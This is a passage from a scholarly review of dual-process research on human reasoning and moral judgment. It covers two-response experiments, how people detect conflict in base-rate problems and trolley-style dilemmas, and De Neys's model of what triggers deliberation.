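The four experiments included 419 people in total. The first relied on instructions alone, the second added the deadline, the third used the dot pattern instead of the deadline, and the fourth used both. In the third, participants picked out the dot pattern before seeing the problem again, so they could deliberate freely about the final answer. In the fourth, they had to remember the pattern until the end.

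Participants also judged syllogisms, in which they had to say whether a conclusion follows from two premises. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" has a believable conclusion that does not follow. Each final answer to a conflict problem completed one of four patterns:

| First answer | Final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
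| Wrong | Correct | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Correct | Correct | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Most people who ended up with the correct answer had given it from the start, whereas a serial account predicts that they would typically start with the wrong answer and correct it. The non-correction rate is the share of correct final answers that were also correct at first. It is 30.0 / (30.0 + 10.1), or about 75%, for base-rate problems and about 88% for syllogisms.

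Guessing cannot explain most of the correct first answers to conflict problems. Someone who guesses between two options is right half the time, whether or not the problem contains a conflict, but people gave the correct answer both times on 91% of no-conflict base-rate problems and 73% of no-conflict syllogisms. They were also fairly consistent. The average participant showed the same pattern on 85% of conflict base-rate problems and 74% of conflict syllogisms. The syllogism result deserves a little more caution, because about 23% of first answers to syllogisms were wrong even without a conflict, and some of the correct first answers to the conflict versions were presumably luck.

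The confidence ratings suggest people often had both answers in mind when they made their first choice. On base-rate problems, those who were wrong both times were 5.6 points less confident in their first answer than people who answered no-conflict problems correctly. Those who were right both times were 6.6 points less confident, which suggests they were also drawn to the stereotypical answer. The drop was much larger among people who changed their answer, which fits De Neys's later model of what starts deliberation.

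For syllogisms, however, people who were wrong both times did not show a statistically reliable drop in confidence, and the time people took to give their first answer showed no consistent pattern in either task. The evidence that people who stick to a wrong answer detect the conflict this early therefore comes mainly from a modest drop in confidence on base-rate problems.

Parallel theories can explain why people register a conflict, but not why they so often choose the correct answer before deliberation could produce it. The hybrid model explains both. Researchers can use the same method to test whether people's first answers to moral dilemmas are sometimes utilitarian.

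### Whether the first answers were intuitive

Bago and De Neys acknowledge that nobody has a principled limit on how long an intuitive answer may take, so a critic can always say that a three-second deadline and a four-dot memory task leave room for some deliberation. They reply that if correct first answers depended on deliberation, they should have become rarer when deliberation became harder. For base-rate problems, people gave correct first and final answers on 27% of trials with instructions alone, 25% with the deadline, 39% with the memory task and 33% with both. For syllogisms, the share rose from 35% with instructions alone to 50% with both the deadline and the memory task.

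That is a good reply, but the increase is strange, since a memory task should not make anyone better at logic. Franssens and De Neys had found that their dot task led to more errors. The difference may be because their problems included several sentences of description, while Bago and De Neys used a single word, which people may find easier to weigh against the numbers. Another possible reason is that Bago and De Neys discarded trials on which participants missed the deadline or misremembered the dots, 16.7% of trials in the experiment with both obstacles. Trials from participants who could remember the dots and still think about the problem would have been kept.

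Dewey, in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, accepts the two-response evidence but disputes part of the conclusion De Neys draws from it. She distinguishes between generating an answer and selecting it. Intuition might bring both answers to mind while people still tend to select one by intuition and the other by deliberation. She thinks researchers should look for better ways to tell which answers are *probably* intuitive, because otherwise they cannot compare intuition with deliberation. Her point is fair, but the non-correction rates suggest that correctness is a poor guide to whether an answer is intuitive in these tasks, because most people who ended up right had selected the right answer within seconds.

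Feiman, in *Conflict paradigms cannot reveal competence*, objects to conflict problems more generally. He compares them to studying how people walk by shackling a heavy weight to their ankles and seeing whether they can complete a lap. When a person answers "lawyer", we learn how she handles group sizes when a stereotype interferes, but little about how well she could use them without it. This counts against using wrong answers to measure people's statistical intuitions, but it matters less for conflict detection, which concerns what happens when two answers do interfere.

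### What the intuitions respond to

De Neys calls the quick sense that the group sizes matter a "logical intuition", but people might be reacting to large numbers without an intuitive grasp of probability or logic.

*When Type 2 Processing Misfires* (2022) reports four experiments on conflict detection. The researchers first partially replicated the standard findings. People were slower and less confident on conflict problems, and looked back at the group sizes more often, whichever answer they gave. The researchers then used problems in which the group sizes were irrelevant, as they would be, for instance, if the person had not been drawn at random. People were again slower and less confident when the numbers went against the stereotype. Slower responses and lower confidence therefore do not distinguish a genuine conflict from a spurious one.

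There is a similar dispute about logic. Bago and De Neys cite experiments in which people liked logically valid conclusions more than invalid ones, and rated them as brighter, without being asked to think about logic. Ghasemi and colleagues (2022) and Meyer-Grant and colleagues (2022) argue that these kinds of effects may come from surface features of the arguments rather than their validity.

Bago and De Neys had already described logical intuition in fairly modest terms, comparing it to recognising a name on a list without being able to recall it unprompted. People might sense that the group sizes count against an answer without being able to explain why, and without doing the calculation a careful reasoner would. An intuition like this could easily be wrong when the numbers look important but are not, so the 2022 experiments do not refute it, though they do make "logical" a generous name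 for it.

In the 2025 experiment *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, 45 people gave quick probability estimates for base-rate problems. The researchers told them to answer some problems according to their beliefs and others according to the statistics. Under both instructions, people gave lower estimates for conflict problems than for no-conflict problems. They also took longer on conflict problems and were slightly less confident (an average rating of 5.27 against 5.54). When told to go by belief, people had no reason to use the group sizes, so the numbers probably influenced them automatically. The researchers limit this conclusion to extreme base rates. A crude reaction to a large number would produce the same result, so the experiment does not settle how people interpret the numbers.

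Whether the competing intuition is logical matters less for explaining what starts deliberation. Two answers can compete and make a person less sure even if one of them rests on a misunderstanding. But because the competing intuition can be mistaken, detecting a conflict is not the same as detecting a mistake. Someone may start to doubt a correct answer because of an irrelevant number.

### People who show no doubt

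An average drop in confidence is a poor measure of how many people noticed the conflict. The average falls by 6 points if everyone loses 6 points, but also if a quarter of people lose 24 and the rest lose none. Early descriptions of conflict detection as nearly flawless relied largely on group averages.

Pennycook argues that people sometimes fail to detect conflict. *What makes us think* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2015) sets out his three-stage account. First, a problem brings one or more intuitive answers to mind. Second, the person may detect a conflict between them. Third, if she does, she starts to deliberate, and may then justify her first answer or override it.

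A wrong answer can therefore arise in two ways. One person never notices that the 995 engineers count against "lawyer". Another notices and thinks about it, but convinces herself that Paul is a lawyer anyway because he sounds like one. Pennycook's experiments with a new base-rate task supported this distinction between failing to detect a conflict and failing to override an answer. More time to think might help the second person, but the first senses no conflict that would prompt her to use it.

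## Conflict detection in moral dilemmas

Moral dilemmas such as the footbridge case have no agreed correct answers, so researchers can ask whether people who refuse to sacrifice one person notice the reasons for doing so, but not whether they sense a mistake. As with Paul and the engineers, this requires a second version of the problem in which nothing counts against the answer.

### Killing five to save one

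Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, built no-conflict versions of sacrificial dilemmas by swapping the number of people who would be killed and saved. In the lever case, the trolley is heading for one man, and pulling the lever would send it towards five people instead. Someone who thinks killing is wrong and someone who only counts lives would both leave the lever alone.

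If a woman refuses in both versions, comparing her answers controls for anything that affects both equally, such as a dislike of taking action, a feeling that trolley stories are silly, or a habit of avoiding the top of a rating scale.

But the reversal also changes how many people die when she refuses, from five in the standard version to one in the no-conflict version. She might feel worse about five deaths, and report less confidence, without ever having been tempted to pull the lever. The comparison is also ambiguous in the same way as the base-rate problems, because the numbers give her an extra reason to refuse in the no-conflict version.

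The comparison is also much cleaner for people who refuse the standard sacrifice than for people who approve of it. Those who approve say yes to one version and no to the other, so a difference in their confidence might come from saying yes rather than no. Białek and De Neys report results for both groups but base their argument on those who refused.

### Doubt among people who refuse

In a first study in 2016, Białek and De Neys found that people who refused to make a sacrifice were slower and less confident when it would have saved more lives than it took. This is a problem for the serial account, but a parallel theorist can say that these people had begun to deliberate about the five lives they could have saved.

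The three 2017 studies kept participants' working memory busy to distinguish the parallel account from the hybrid one. Online participants each judged four dilemmas, two in the standard version and two in the no-conflict version. One was the lever case. In the others, a military commander could divert an airliner so that a stray missile hit a smaller airliner instead, a night watchman could redirect deadly fumes from one hospital room to another, and a group trapped in a flooding cave could get out only by dynamiting the guide stuck in the entrance.

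Participants read the background first and then saw a pattern of dots to remember. Half saw five dots scattered in a four-by-four grid, and the rest saw four dots in a line, which takes hardly any effort to remember. All participants then read the part of the dilemma that stated the choice, answered, gave a rating, and picked the pattern out of four options. Showing the dots before the background might have kept people from following the story, and showing them after the choice could have let people decide before the memory load began.

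| Study | People analysed | Question | Yes, standard version | Yes, no-conflict version | Change in rating among those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 | Would you do it? | 80% | 11.6% | Confidence lower by 0.66 |
| 2 | 141 | Is it morally acceptable? | 66.3% | 12.6% | Confidence lower by 0.64 |
| 3 | 151 | Is it morally acceptable? | 70.9% | 15.3% | Difficulty and conflict higher by 0.60 |

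All ratings used a seven-point scale. Instead of measuring confidence, the third study asked people directly how hard the decision was and how conflicted they felt. This addressed the possible objection that confidence means little when people haven't been told there is a right answer. The size of the effect barely changed.

The harder dot pattern did not reliably shrink the effect in any study. When the 175 people who refused were pooled across studies, the standard version lowered ratings by 0.63 points, and load made no detectable difference. Because failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that none exists, Białek and De Neys also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. A model in which only the version of the dilemma mattered predicted the data at least 32 times better than one in which load could alter the version's effect. The hybrid model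 predicts this result, whereas the parallel account predicts that the doubt would fade under load.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether the dot task stopped people from deliberating. The same task disrupts performance on reasoning problems, which is a good reason to think it did. But there was no deadline, and people under the heavier load still typically took about 14 to 18 seconds to read the choice and answer it. In the second and third studies, the heavier load also had no reliable effect on people's verdicts. Perhaps those verdicts did not depend on deliberation, or perhaps people had enough working memory left for a thought as short as "five is more than one".

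The choice of dilemmas also matters. Only a minority of participants refused these sacrifices, and none of the dilemmas was a footbridge case. Someone might feel torn about pulling a lever, yet find the thought of pushing a person so repellent that they hardly consider how many lives it would save. As in the base-rate studies, the average also doesn't show how many people felt any doubt.

In all three 2017 studies, people who refused took about equally long over both versions, so the slowing found in 2016 did not replicate. Białek and De Neys suggest that their timer obscured a small difference because it included the time people spent reading the second half of the dilemma. This is plausible, but it means that the 2017 evidence consists entirely of people's reports about their own state of mind.

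An experiment that Koop published in 2013 depends less on self-report. As Białek and De Neys describe it, participants read a dilemma and then moved a mouse pointer from the centre of the screen to one of two answers in the upper corners. If the other answer also attracts someone, her path should bend towards it. On the serial account, people who approve should start towards refusal and then turn, while people who refuse should go straight to their answer. Koop found that paths were more curved for dilemmas with a conflict than for control problems, and that the extra curvature was the same whichever answer people gave. Gürçay and Baron later replicated the result. It does not distinguish between the parallel and hybrid accounts, since people could have deliberated before they moved the mouse.

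Białek and De Neys raise the possibility that Greene's theory was a hybrid one from the start. On this reading, understanding a dilemma requires some grasp that there is something to be said for each side. They take no position on what Greene had in mind, but point out that nobody had tested the alternatives against one another. If the hybrid reading is right, a drop in confidence among people who refuse the sacrifice doesn't threaten the corrective model, because they could grasp the case for the sacrifice intuitively and still need deliberation to *choose* it. To test whether choosing it takes deliberation, researchers have to look at the people who approve and find out what they would have said before they had time to think.

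### Two answers to the same dilemma

In *The intuitive greater good*, Bago and De Neys did this in four studies that applied the two-response paradigm to sacrificial dilemmas. Time pressure and a dot pattern again hampered deliberation before the first answer. As with the base-rate problems, each pair of answers fits one of four patterns, and the corrective model makes a prediction about each:

| First answer | Final answer | What the corrective model predicts |
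|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | Common, because people often do not deliberate or do not override their intuition |
| Refuse | Approve | The usual route to a utilitarian response |
| Approve | Approve | Rare, because approval needs deliberation |
| Approve | Refuse | Rare, for the same reason |

If people have to correct a deontological intuition to reach a utilitarian response, the non-correction rate for utilitarian responses should be close to zero. Bago and De Neys found that it was above 70%, meaning that fewer than 30 out of every 100 people who approved of a sacrifice after thinking about it had refused it at first. This rate is near the 75% that the same researchers had found for correct answers to base-rate problems.

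The non-correction rate can be compared with the rate expected if people's first and final answers were unrelated, as well as with zero. That expected rate equals the share of all first answers that were approvals. It would be 50% if people had chosen their first answers by coin toss, and 70% if 70% of first answers had been approvals. The non-correction rate is therefore poor evidence of how stable people's judgments are. It is better evidence against the corrective model, which does not easily explain why so many first answers are approvals.

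Answers to the no-conflict versions are evidence against the idea that fast approvals are guesses by people who could not take in the dilemma under pressure. In the studies by Białek and De Neys, between 12% and 15% of answers to these versions approved of killing several people to save one, and the heavier cognitive load did not reliably raise this figure. People who were guessing would have approved about half the time. The same comparison rules out a simple liking for action as the cause of fast approvals, since people with that liking would approve of acting in both versions.

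Bago and De Neys replaced the corrective model with a hybrid one in which the two intuitions vary in strength. The stronger intuition determines the first answer, and the gap between them determines how settled that answer is. A person who approves at first should be confident and keep her answer if she feels a strong pull towards saving the five and a faint reluctance to cause harm, but less confident and more likely to change it if she feels both about equally. The same applies to people who refuse at first, and this symmetry is the model's main departure from Greene's theory.

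Greene has accepted that sacrificial dilemmas do not involve a conflict between fast and slow processes, but he maintains that the competing responses come from distinct emotional and rational processes. Both claims can be true if the reasoning is very quick.

Utilitarian judgment may be quick in these experiments and slower elsewhere. The arithmetic of a sacrificial dilemma is trivial, since five is more than one and the text states both numbers. A utilitarian judgment about how to divide a hospital's budget would require someone to work out the consequences before comparing them, and we would probably learn little about that kind of judgment from a first answer under a deadline. Sacrificial dilemmas also have a familiar form. By the time participants reach the choice, they have read about a threat, some potential victims and a piece of equipment, and they may well have guessed what is coming.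 Any thinking they do while reading the background happens before the clock starts and before they have any dots to remember.

Bago and De Neys could answer that if comparing five lives with one takes so little time and working memory, it is an intuition by their definition, even though adults once had to learn to count. This seems right given that definition, but it narrows the finding to the claim that people can *apply* a preference for saving more lives intuitively when someone else has done the sums. The corrective model was mostly a theory about such cases, so the finding still counts against it.

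Economic games show a pattern similar to the one in sacrificial dilemmas. *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, by Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, reports seven studies using two-response versions of these games, in which participants chose between keeping more for themselves and doing better by others. Theorists disagree about whether people are intuitively selfish and must deliberate to be generous, or the reverse. In these studies, participants mostly made both kinds of choice intuitively, without correcting an earlier one. The games involve no deaths or forbidden acts, so the result in sacrificial dilemmas is unlikely to be specific to trolley stories. However, both sets of studies use the same method and share any weaknesses it has.

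### Why either answer can look slow

If people approve of a sacrifice only after overriding an impulse to refuse, they should take longer to approve than to refuse. Greene and his colleagues used this reasoning to explain the slow approvals in their 2001 study.

In *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) examined those data dilemma by dilemma. The personal dilemmas included some that almost everyone rejects at once, such as whether an architect may push his hated boss off a building. These drew many very fast refusals and almost no approvals, which lowered the average response time for refusals. Once McGuire and colleagues removed the dilemmas that hardly anyone endorsed, the pattern disappeared. Greene's 2009 restatement of his theory was a reply to this paper. He agreed that they had overturned his interpretation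 of the response times, but defended the theory with later evidence of other kinds.

The trouble is more general than a few badly chosen items, because people tend to be slow when they are torn. Suppose that nobody ever overrides anything. People who feel a strong pull one way answer in 5 seconds, and people who feel evenly torn take 10 seconds and then split equally. Now give 100 people a footbridge-like dilemma in which 70 feel a strong pull to refuse and 30 are torn:

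- Of the 85 who refuse, 70 took 5 seconds and 15 took 10, for an average of about 5.9 seconds.
- All 15 who approve took 10 seconds.

Approving looks much slower, as the corrective model predicts. In a lever-like dilemma, where 70 people feel a strong pull to approve, the same arithmetic makes refusing look slower. The rarer answer is slow in each case because only people who are torn give it. People who are torn take equally long whichever answer they choose.

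Baron and Gürçay (2017) used this logic in *A meta-analysis of response-time tests of the sequential two-systems model*. They estimated how inclined each person was to give utilitarian responses (A) and how strongly each dilemma discouraged them (D), using a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of a utilitarian response is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(A − D))

When A equals D, the two answers are equally likely. A serial corrective model still predicts that approving will take longer at that point, because people who approve must first produce a refusal and then override it. Across 26 data sets, Baron and Gürçay found that people took equally long to give either answer at that point.

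This is better evidence than a raw comparison of averages, and it supports the same conclusion as the two-response studies without relying on deadlines or having participants memorize dot patterns. However, it is evidence only against a particular sequence of intuition and deliberation. Response times could also match because people on both sides deliberate, some to override an intuition and others to find reasons for keeping it.

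In *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas*, Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo (2019) asked people directly how conflicted they felt. They gave three samples dilemmas in which the case for the sacrifice ranged from weak to very strong. People felt more conflicted in the middle of this range than at either end. When the case was weak, those who leaned towards approving the sacrifice felt more conflicted, and when it was strong, those who leaned towards refusing did. Conflict therefore accompanies responses that go against the stronger side of a dilemma and has no special link with utilitarian responses. Botvinick and colleagues' formula for conflict behaves in much the same way.

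### A model with room for conflict

The experiments so far compare averages between dilemmas. Another approach is to fit a statistical model to many answers from each person and estimate how often that person detected a conflict. The most widely used model of this kind, the CNI model, does not estimate this.

The letters in the CNI model's name stand for consequences, norms and inaction. With probability C, a person answers according to the consequences. If she does not, she follows the relevant moral norm with probability N. If neither happens, she is uncertain and does nothing with probability I. Researchers estimate these values from four versions of each dilemma. The versions differ in whether the benefits outweigh the costs, and in whether following the norm means not acting or stepping in to prevent a harm. Norms and consequences agree in two versions and conflict in the other two.

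In this model consequences win whenever they come into play, so a person can never be torn between them and a norm. The probability that she is uncertain is (1 − C)(1 − N), whether the two clash or agree. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, propose a Conflict model that changes what happens in the dilemmas with a clash:

1. With probability Con, the person detects the conflict.
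2. If she detects it, then with probability Res she resolves it. She decides in favour of consequences with probability C / (C + N), and otherwise in favour of the norm.
3. If she detects it and cannot resolve it, she skips the dilemma.
4. If she does not detect it, she answers as in the CNI model, except that she may also skip when uncertain.

With made-up values of C = 0.3, N = 0.6, Con = 0.5 and Res = 0.8, she detects the conflict in half of all such dilemmas. She skips 10% of the dilemmas because she cannot resolve the conflict, follows the norm after detecting a conflict in about 27%, and goes with the consequences after detecting one in about 13%. In another 21%, she follows the norm without noticing any conflict. Her answer is the same whether or not she noticed a conflict before following the norm. Only an unresolved conflict leads to a distinctive response, so researchers have to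 use the model to infer the rest from the overall pattern of answers.

The method therefore depends on the skip option, and Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested whether people use it for the intended reason. In an experiment with 1,013 people, they told one group that undecided people typically skip at least 25% of the time, and another group that they skip at most 10% of the time. On dilemmas with a conflict, the first group skipped about 13% of the time and the second about 2%. As intended, the instruction mainly changed the estimates of how often people resolved a conflict and had no clear effect on the estimates of how often they detected one.

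After every judgment, the same participants rated how torn they felt on a seven-point scale. Their ratings were about two points higher when norms and consequences clashed. This gap is much larger than the one Białek and De Neys found, but the control dilemmas may be part of the reason. Some of them asked whether to let someone die to spare others a trivial inconvenience, a choice unlikely to make people feel torn.

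The model's estimates of conflict detection agreed only modestly with these ratings. People with higher estimates tended to report a bigger difference in how torn they felt, with a correlation of 0.34 in the group encouraged to skip and 0.13 in the other. In the second group, the estimate was a very poor predictor of a given person's experience, probably because people there rarely skipped, which left few unresolved conflicts for fitting the model. More surprisingly, in a separate experiment where 787 people judged criticisms of utilitarian and deontological answers, those with higher estimates of conflict detection were more likely to find the criticism of their own position compelling.

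A third experiment tested how the option to skip a dilemma affects the remaining answers. About half of the 605 participants had to choose between action and inaction, as in most studies of moral judgment, and the rest could also skip. When people skipped a dilemma with a clash, they usually felt more torn than confident, and they took longer than when they skipped one without a clash. The few skips on dilemmas without a clash seem to have been quick guesses.

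Participants who could skip were more confident in the answers they gave. Without the option to skip, people who chose to act in a dilemma with a clash were as likely to feel mainly torn as mainly confident. With the option, confidence was somewhat more common. The option may not have made anyone more confident, since average confidence also rises if the most conflicted people skip. Either way, the result suggests that forced-choice measures record verdicts from people who do not really have one.

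Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer found that the Conflict model fitted the data considerably better than the CNI model with a skip option added. Some of the CNI model's poorer fit comes from its assumption that C and N stay the same across all four versions of a dilemma. But the Conflict model also fitted better than a version of the CNI model without that assumption, so the steps for detecting and resolving conflict also contribute to its better fit.

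The model does not show whether people detect conflict intuitively. Participants had no deadline and nothing to hold in memory, and in the third experiment the timer started only after they had read the scenario, so they could already have been weighing both sides for some time. The evidence on that question still comes from load and two-response studies, which required participants to approve or refuse. Some of those responses presumably came from people who would rather have skipped, and people with no settled answer at first may have given one almost at random and then changed it.

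## What turns detected conflict into deliberation

People can notice a conflict without deliberating about it. In the two-response experiments on base rates, people who kept the stereotyped answer were slightly unsure of it from the start, so something besides doubt must determine whether a person starts to deliberate. Psychologists have developed their accounts of this step mostly by studying reasoning problems, so applying them to moral dilemmas often requires some extrapolation.

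### The feeling of rightness

Valerie Thompson, who pioneered the two-response method, proposed that an intuitive answer comes with a feeling of rightness, the person's sense of how likely the answer is to be correct. Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, explain that a strong feeling of rightness often leads people to accept their first answer with little further thought, while a weak one often leads them to deliberate.

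To test this, experimenters ask people to rate the feeling straight after their first answer, then record how long they reconsider and whether they change their minds. In *We know what stops you from thinking forever*, Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023) report that the ratings predict deliberation.

Conflict can weaken the feeling that an answer is right, and so can a lack of fluency, meaning that the answer came slowly or with difficulty. In the footbridge case, a woman who instantly decides not to push the man might notice that pushing him would save five lives and still feel sure enough of her answer not to deliberate. Someone whose answer came slowly might reconsider it even without a competing answer in mind.

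The feeling of rightness is part of the meta-reasoning framework that Rakefet Ackerman and Thompson published in 2017. The framework distinguishes thinking about a problem from monitoring how that thinking is going. Someone reading a dilemma works out who will die and what she could do about it. She also has some sense of how well she is doing, and uses it to decide whether to continue, answer, give up or ask for help.

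People cannot directly check whether they are right, so this sense relies on cues, which can mislead them. Besides fluency, Ackerman and Morsanyi mention time pressure, how believable a conclusion is, and people's beliefs about their own expertise. Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so an experimenter can test whether a strong feeling of rightness keeps people from deliberating, but not whether they were right to trust that feeling.

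*Metacognition in moral decisions* (Vega, Mata and colleagues, 2021) examines the feeling of rightness in moral intuitions. De Neys cites the study as further evidence that people who give a utilitarian response after deliberation typically gave it at first too. This would happen if most first answers felt right enough to keep, or if people thought hard and settled on the same answer. Researchers measure how long people spend reconsidering, as well as whether they change their answers, because the time helps to distinguish these possibilities.

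### Failing to notice and failing to override

Conflict has a more central role in the three-stage model of Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler, in which a person starts to deliberate when she detects a conflict between her intuitions. The model's distinction between failing to detect a conflict and failing to override an answer needs some adjustment for moral dilemmas.

Suppose two people refuse to push the man. One never registers that the five lives count in favour of pushing. The other does, but after deliberating finds reasons to stand by her refusal. She may have considered the matter carefully and been right to refuse, so it would be wrong to say that she failed to override her first answer.

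The distinction still matters for what would change their minds. Ten extra minutes would do little for someone who sees nothing to think about, but a friend who asks "What about the five?" might get her started. The other person has already considered the five, so the same question would add nothing new. An experimenter who recorded only their verdicts could not distinguish the two people, and one who recorded only deliberation time could not tell whether someone was testing her first answer or defending it.

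The model does not specify how much conflict is enough to trigger deliberation. It also does not account for deliberation that may occur when a person has no intuitions, for instance about an entirely unfamiliar problem. Pennycook (2023) acknowledges the second gap in *Deliberation is (probably) triggered and sustained by multiple mechanisms*. De Neys's 2022 model is an attempt to fill both.

### Why an answer that needs deliberation cannot start it

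De Neys argues that conflict cannot trigger deliberation if only deliberation can produce certain answers (exclusivity). A woman who intuitively refuses to push the man would have to start deliberating before she had a competing answer in mind.

Some theorists have tried to avoid this circle by proposing low-effort deliberation that checks each intuition and triggers more effort if it finds a conflict. De Neys replies that if this check can produce the case for pushing, producing it doesn't require effortful deliberation, and if it can't, there is nothing to compare with the refusal. A separate third system that compares intuition with deliberation has the same problem, since deliberation still has to supply one side of the comparison.

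De Neys argues that if intuition and deliberation ran in parallel, people would waste effort on questions with obvious answers. They would also have to delay every intuitive answer until deliberation caught up, or else answer without knowing whether the two agreed. The remaining possibility is that people who have an intuition deliberate only when something external makes them. De Neys accepts that this is coherent, but it doesn't explain why some people get beyond their first intuition unprompted.

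De Neys concludes that if conflict is what starts deliberation, intuition must be able to supply both answers. Besides the two-response experiments, he cites studies in which hampering deliberation made only a modest difference. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) found that it reduced accuracy on a wide range of reasoning problems from 62% to 52%. In Rand's 2019 meta-analysis of economic games, limiting deliberation or favouring intuition increased prosocial choices by 3.1% on average. These experiments cannot refute exclusivity, since people may still have deliberated a little, so De Neys also needs the argument about circularity.

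Under this argument, a woman could still deliberate because her only intuition was weak, and discover the case for pushing along the way. But she would then have no reliable internal sign of when to deliberate, as De Neys concludes about models that keep exclusivity. The sign would be unreliable because her refusal might feel strong in the cases where deliberation would have overturned it.

In *A good architecture for fast and slow thinking, but exclusivity is exclusively in the past*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) object that De Neys is attacking exclusivity, a view reasoning researchers abandoned about two decades ago. They say these researchers had long accepted that a deliberate procedure can become automatic with practice. Newman and Thompson also say that the field gave up exclusivity long ago. De Neys disputes the date. He cites a 2000 paper in which Stanovich and Richard West expected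 people with greater cognitive capacity to reason better. On his reading, they expected this because correct answers required demanding deliberation. He agrees that Stanovich no longer holds this view.

Stanovich and Toplak limit their claim to research on reasoning. In moral psychology, exclusivity was the central assumption of the corrective model, so the argument against exclusivity applies to that model whoever is right about the history.

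### A threshold for uncertainty

In De Neys's own model, a dilemma brings to mind intuitions of different strengths. An intuition is stronger the more thoroughly a person has learned to connect it with that kind of situation, although De Neys admits that there is little direct evidence for this part. Uncertainty depends on how close together the strengths are:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions, each between 0 and 1. Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold. The monitoring is itself intuitive and takes no effort, so the model doesn't presuppose deliberation to explain how deliberation starts.

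If the threshold were 0.7 (a made-up value), a man who feels a pull of 0.9 against pushing and 0.3 towards saving the five would have a U of 0.4. He would detect the conflict and might feel a twinge of doubt, but he would refuse without deliberating. A woman who feels pulls of 0.8 and 0.6 would also detect a conflict, but her pulls are close enough to give a U of 0.8, so she would start to deliberate.

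The strengths of the two intuitions can change before deliberation begins. One may come to mind first and level off while the other is still growing, so that uncertainty crosses the threshold for deliberation only once the second is nearly as strong as the first.

Deliberation then changes the strengths further, and this feedback eventually stops it. Suppose the woman decides that numbers should not settle the matter, and the pull towards saving the five falls from 0.6 to 0.4. U drops to 0.6 and she stops deliberating. If she instead looks for a good reason to refuse and cannot find one, the pull against pushing might fall from 0.8 to 0.7. U then rises to 0.9 and she keeps deliberating.

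A bad argument would end her deliberation as effectively as a good one if it left the same gap between the two strengths. De Neys stresses that people can use deliberation to justify the answer they started with, and that deliberating does not make an answer correct.

### Weak and strong ties

U depends only on the difference in strength between two intuitions, so someone mildly inclined both ways (0.5 and 0.5) has the same uncertainty as someone strongly torn (0.9 and 0.9). The measure of conflict that Botvinick and colleagues proposed for the anterior cingulate cortex distinguishes these two people because it multiplies the two activations.

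De Neys recognises the problem and suggests that U could take account of absolute strength as well:

U = (1 − |I₁ − I₂|) × I₁ × I₂

| Strengths | Original U | Cingulate measure | Revised U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 and 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For equally strong intuitions, the revised formula matches the cingulate measure. But the last two rows show that it loses an advantage of the original. In the original formula, a weak intuition with no competitor produces a good deal of uncertainty, and having no intuition at all produces the maximum. That is how the model explains why people deliberate about unfamiliar problems. In the revised formula, multiplying by zero removes the uncertainty in both cases, so the model would predict that people never deliberate about these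 problems. A workable formula probably needs one term for conflict and another for the lack of any good answer.

De Neys calls the revision speculative and leaves the choice between the two versions to future experiments. Rosas and colleagues found that people feel most conflicted when the case for a sacrifice is neither weak nor very strong, which fits either version. A better test would compare two kinds of dilemma that divide people equally, one with strong considerations on both sides and one with weak ones. The first could be killing one person to save several, and the second telling a small lie to spare several people a minor embarrassment. If people deliberated longer about the killing, that would be evidence against the original formula, although they might also do so because more was at stake.

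### Being sure that an answer is wrong

Newman and Thompson think De Neys has renamed one part of the meta-reasoning framework, since uncertainty is roughly the opposite of a feeling of rightness. They also argue that his model cannot explain why people sometimes feel certain that an answer is wrong. Someone who does not know the capital of Botswana can still be sure that it isn't Edinburgh. A firefighter may suddenly feel strongly that something is wrong and that everyone has to leave the building.

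De Neys answers that a feeling of wrongness can be represented as a very weak intuition. In the Botswana example, "Edinburgh" has hardly any strength, so uncertainty (U) is high and the person looks for another answer. This account works for that example, but it doesn't distinguish someone who is certain that an answer is wrong from someone who has no idea. In a moral dilemma, a person who finds both options repugnant and a person who has never considered the matter could have the same U, although they would probably deliberate differently.

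The firefighter is a harder case because he needs to leave the burning building at once, while the model predicts that high uncertainty would make him stay and deliberate. "Get out" could instead be treated in the model as a single strong intuition that he follows without deliberating. This predicts the right behaviour, but his feeling that something is wrong then plays no part in the explanation.

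De Neys objects to theories that rely on fluency. If a wrong answer feels less fluent than a right one, something must cause the difference, and he thinks the cause will turn out to be a competing intuition. Lower fluency would then be a sign of conflict rather than an alternative explanation for deliberation. He says he would add separate feelings of rightness and wrongness to his model if experiments showed that they affected deliberation differently, for example in how long people reconsider or how often they change their answers.

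### Whether thinking is worth the effort

A person can be badly torn and still have no reason to think any longer. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) proposed a theory that allows for this in *The expected value of control*. For each amount of mental effort, a person weights the value of every possible outcome by its probability, adds these up and subtracts the cost of the effort:

EVC(s) = Σᵢ P(oᵢ | s) × V(oᵢ) − C(s)

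Here s is the kind and amount of control, P(oᵢ | s) is the probability of outcome i given that control, V(oᵢ) is the value of that outcome, and C(s) is the cost of the control. According to the theory, people choose the control with the highest expected value.

Suppose a woman facing a dilemma feels a pull of 0.9 towards each of the two answers. She values choosing the answer she would endorse on full reflection at 10, and choosing the other at 0. If she answers now, she has a 50% chance of choosing the one she would endorse, so the expected value is 5. Deliberating would subtract 2 from the value she gets.

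- If the dilemma is new to her and thinking would raise that chance to 80%, deliberation is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6. She should think.
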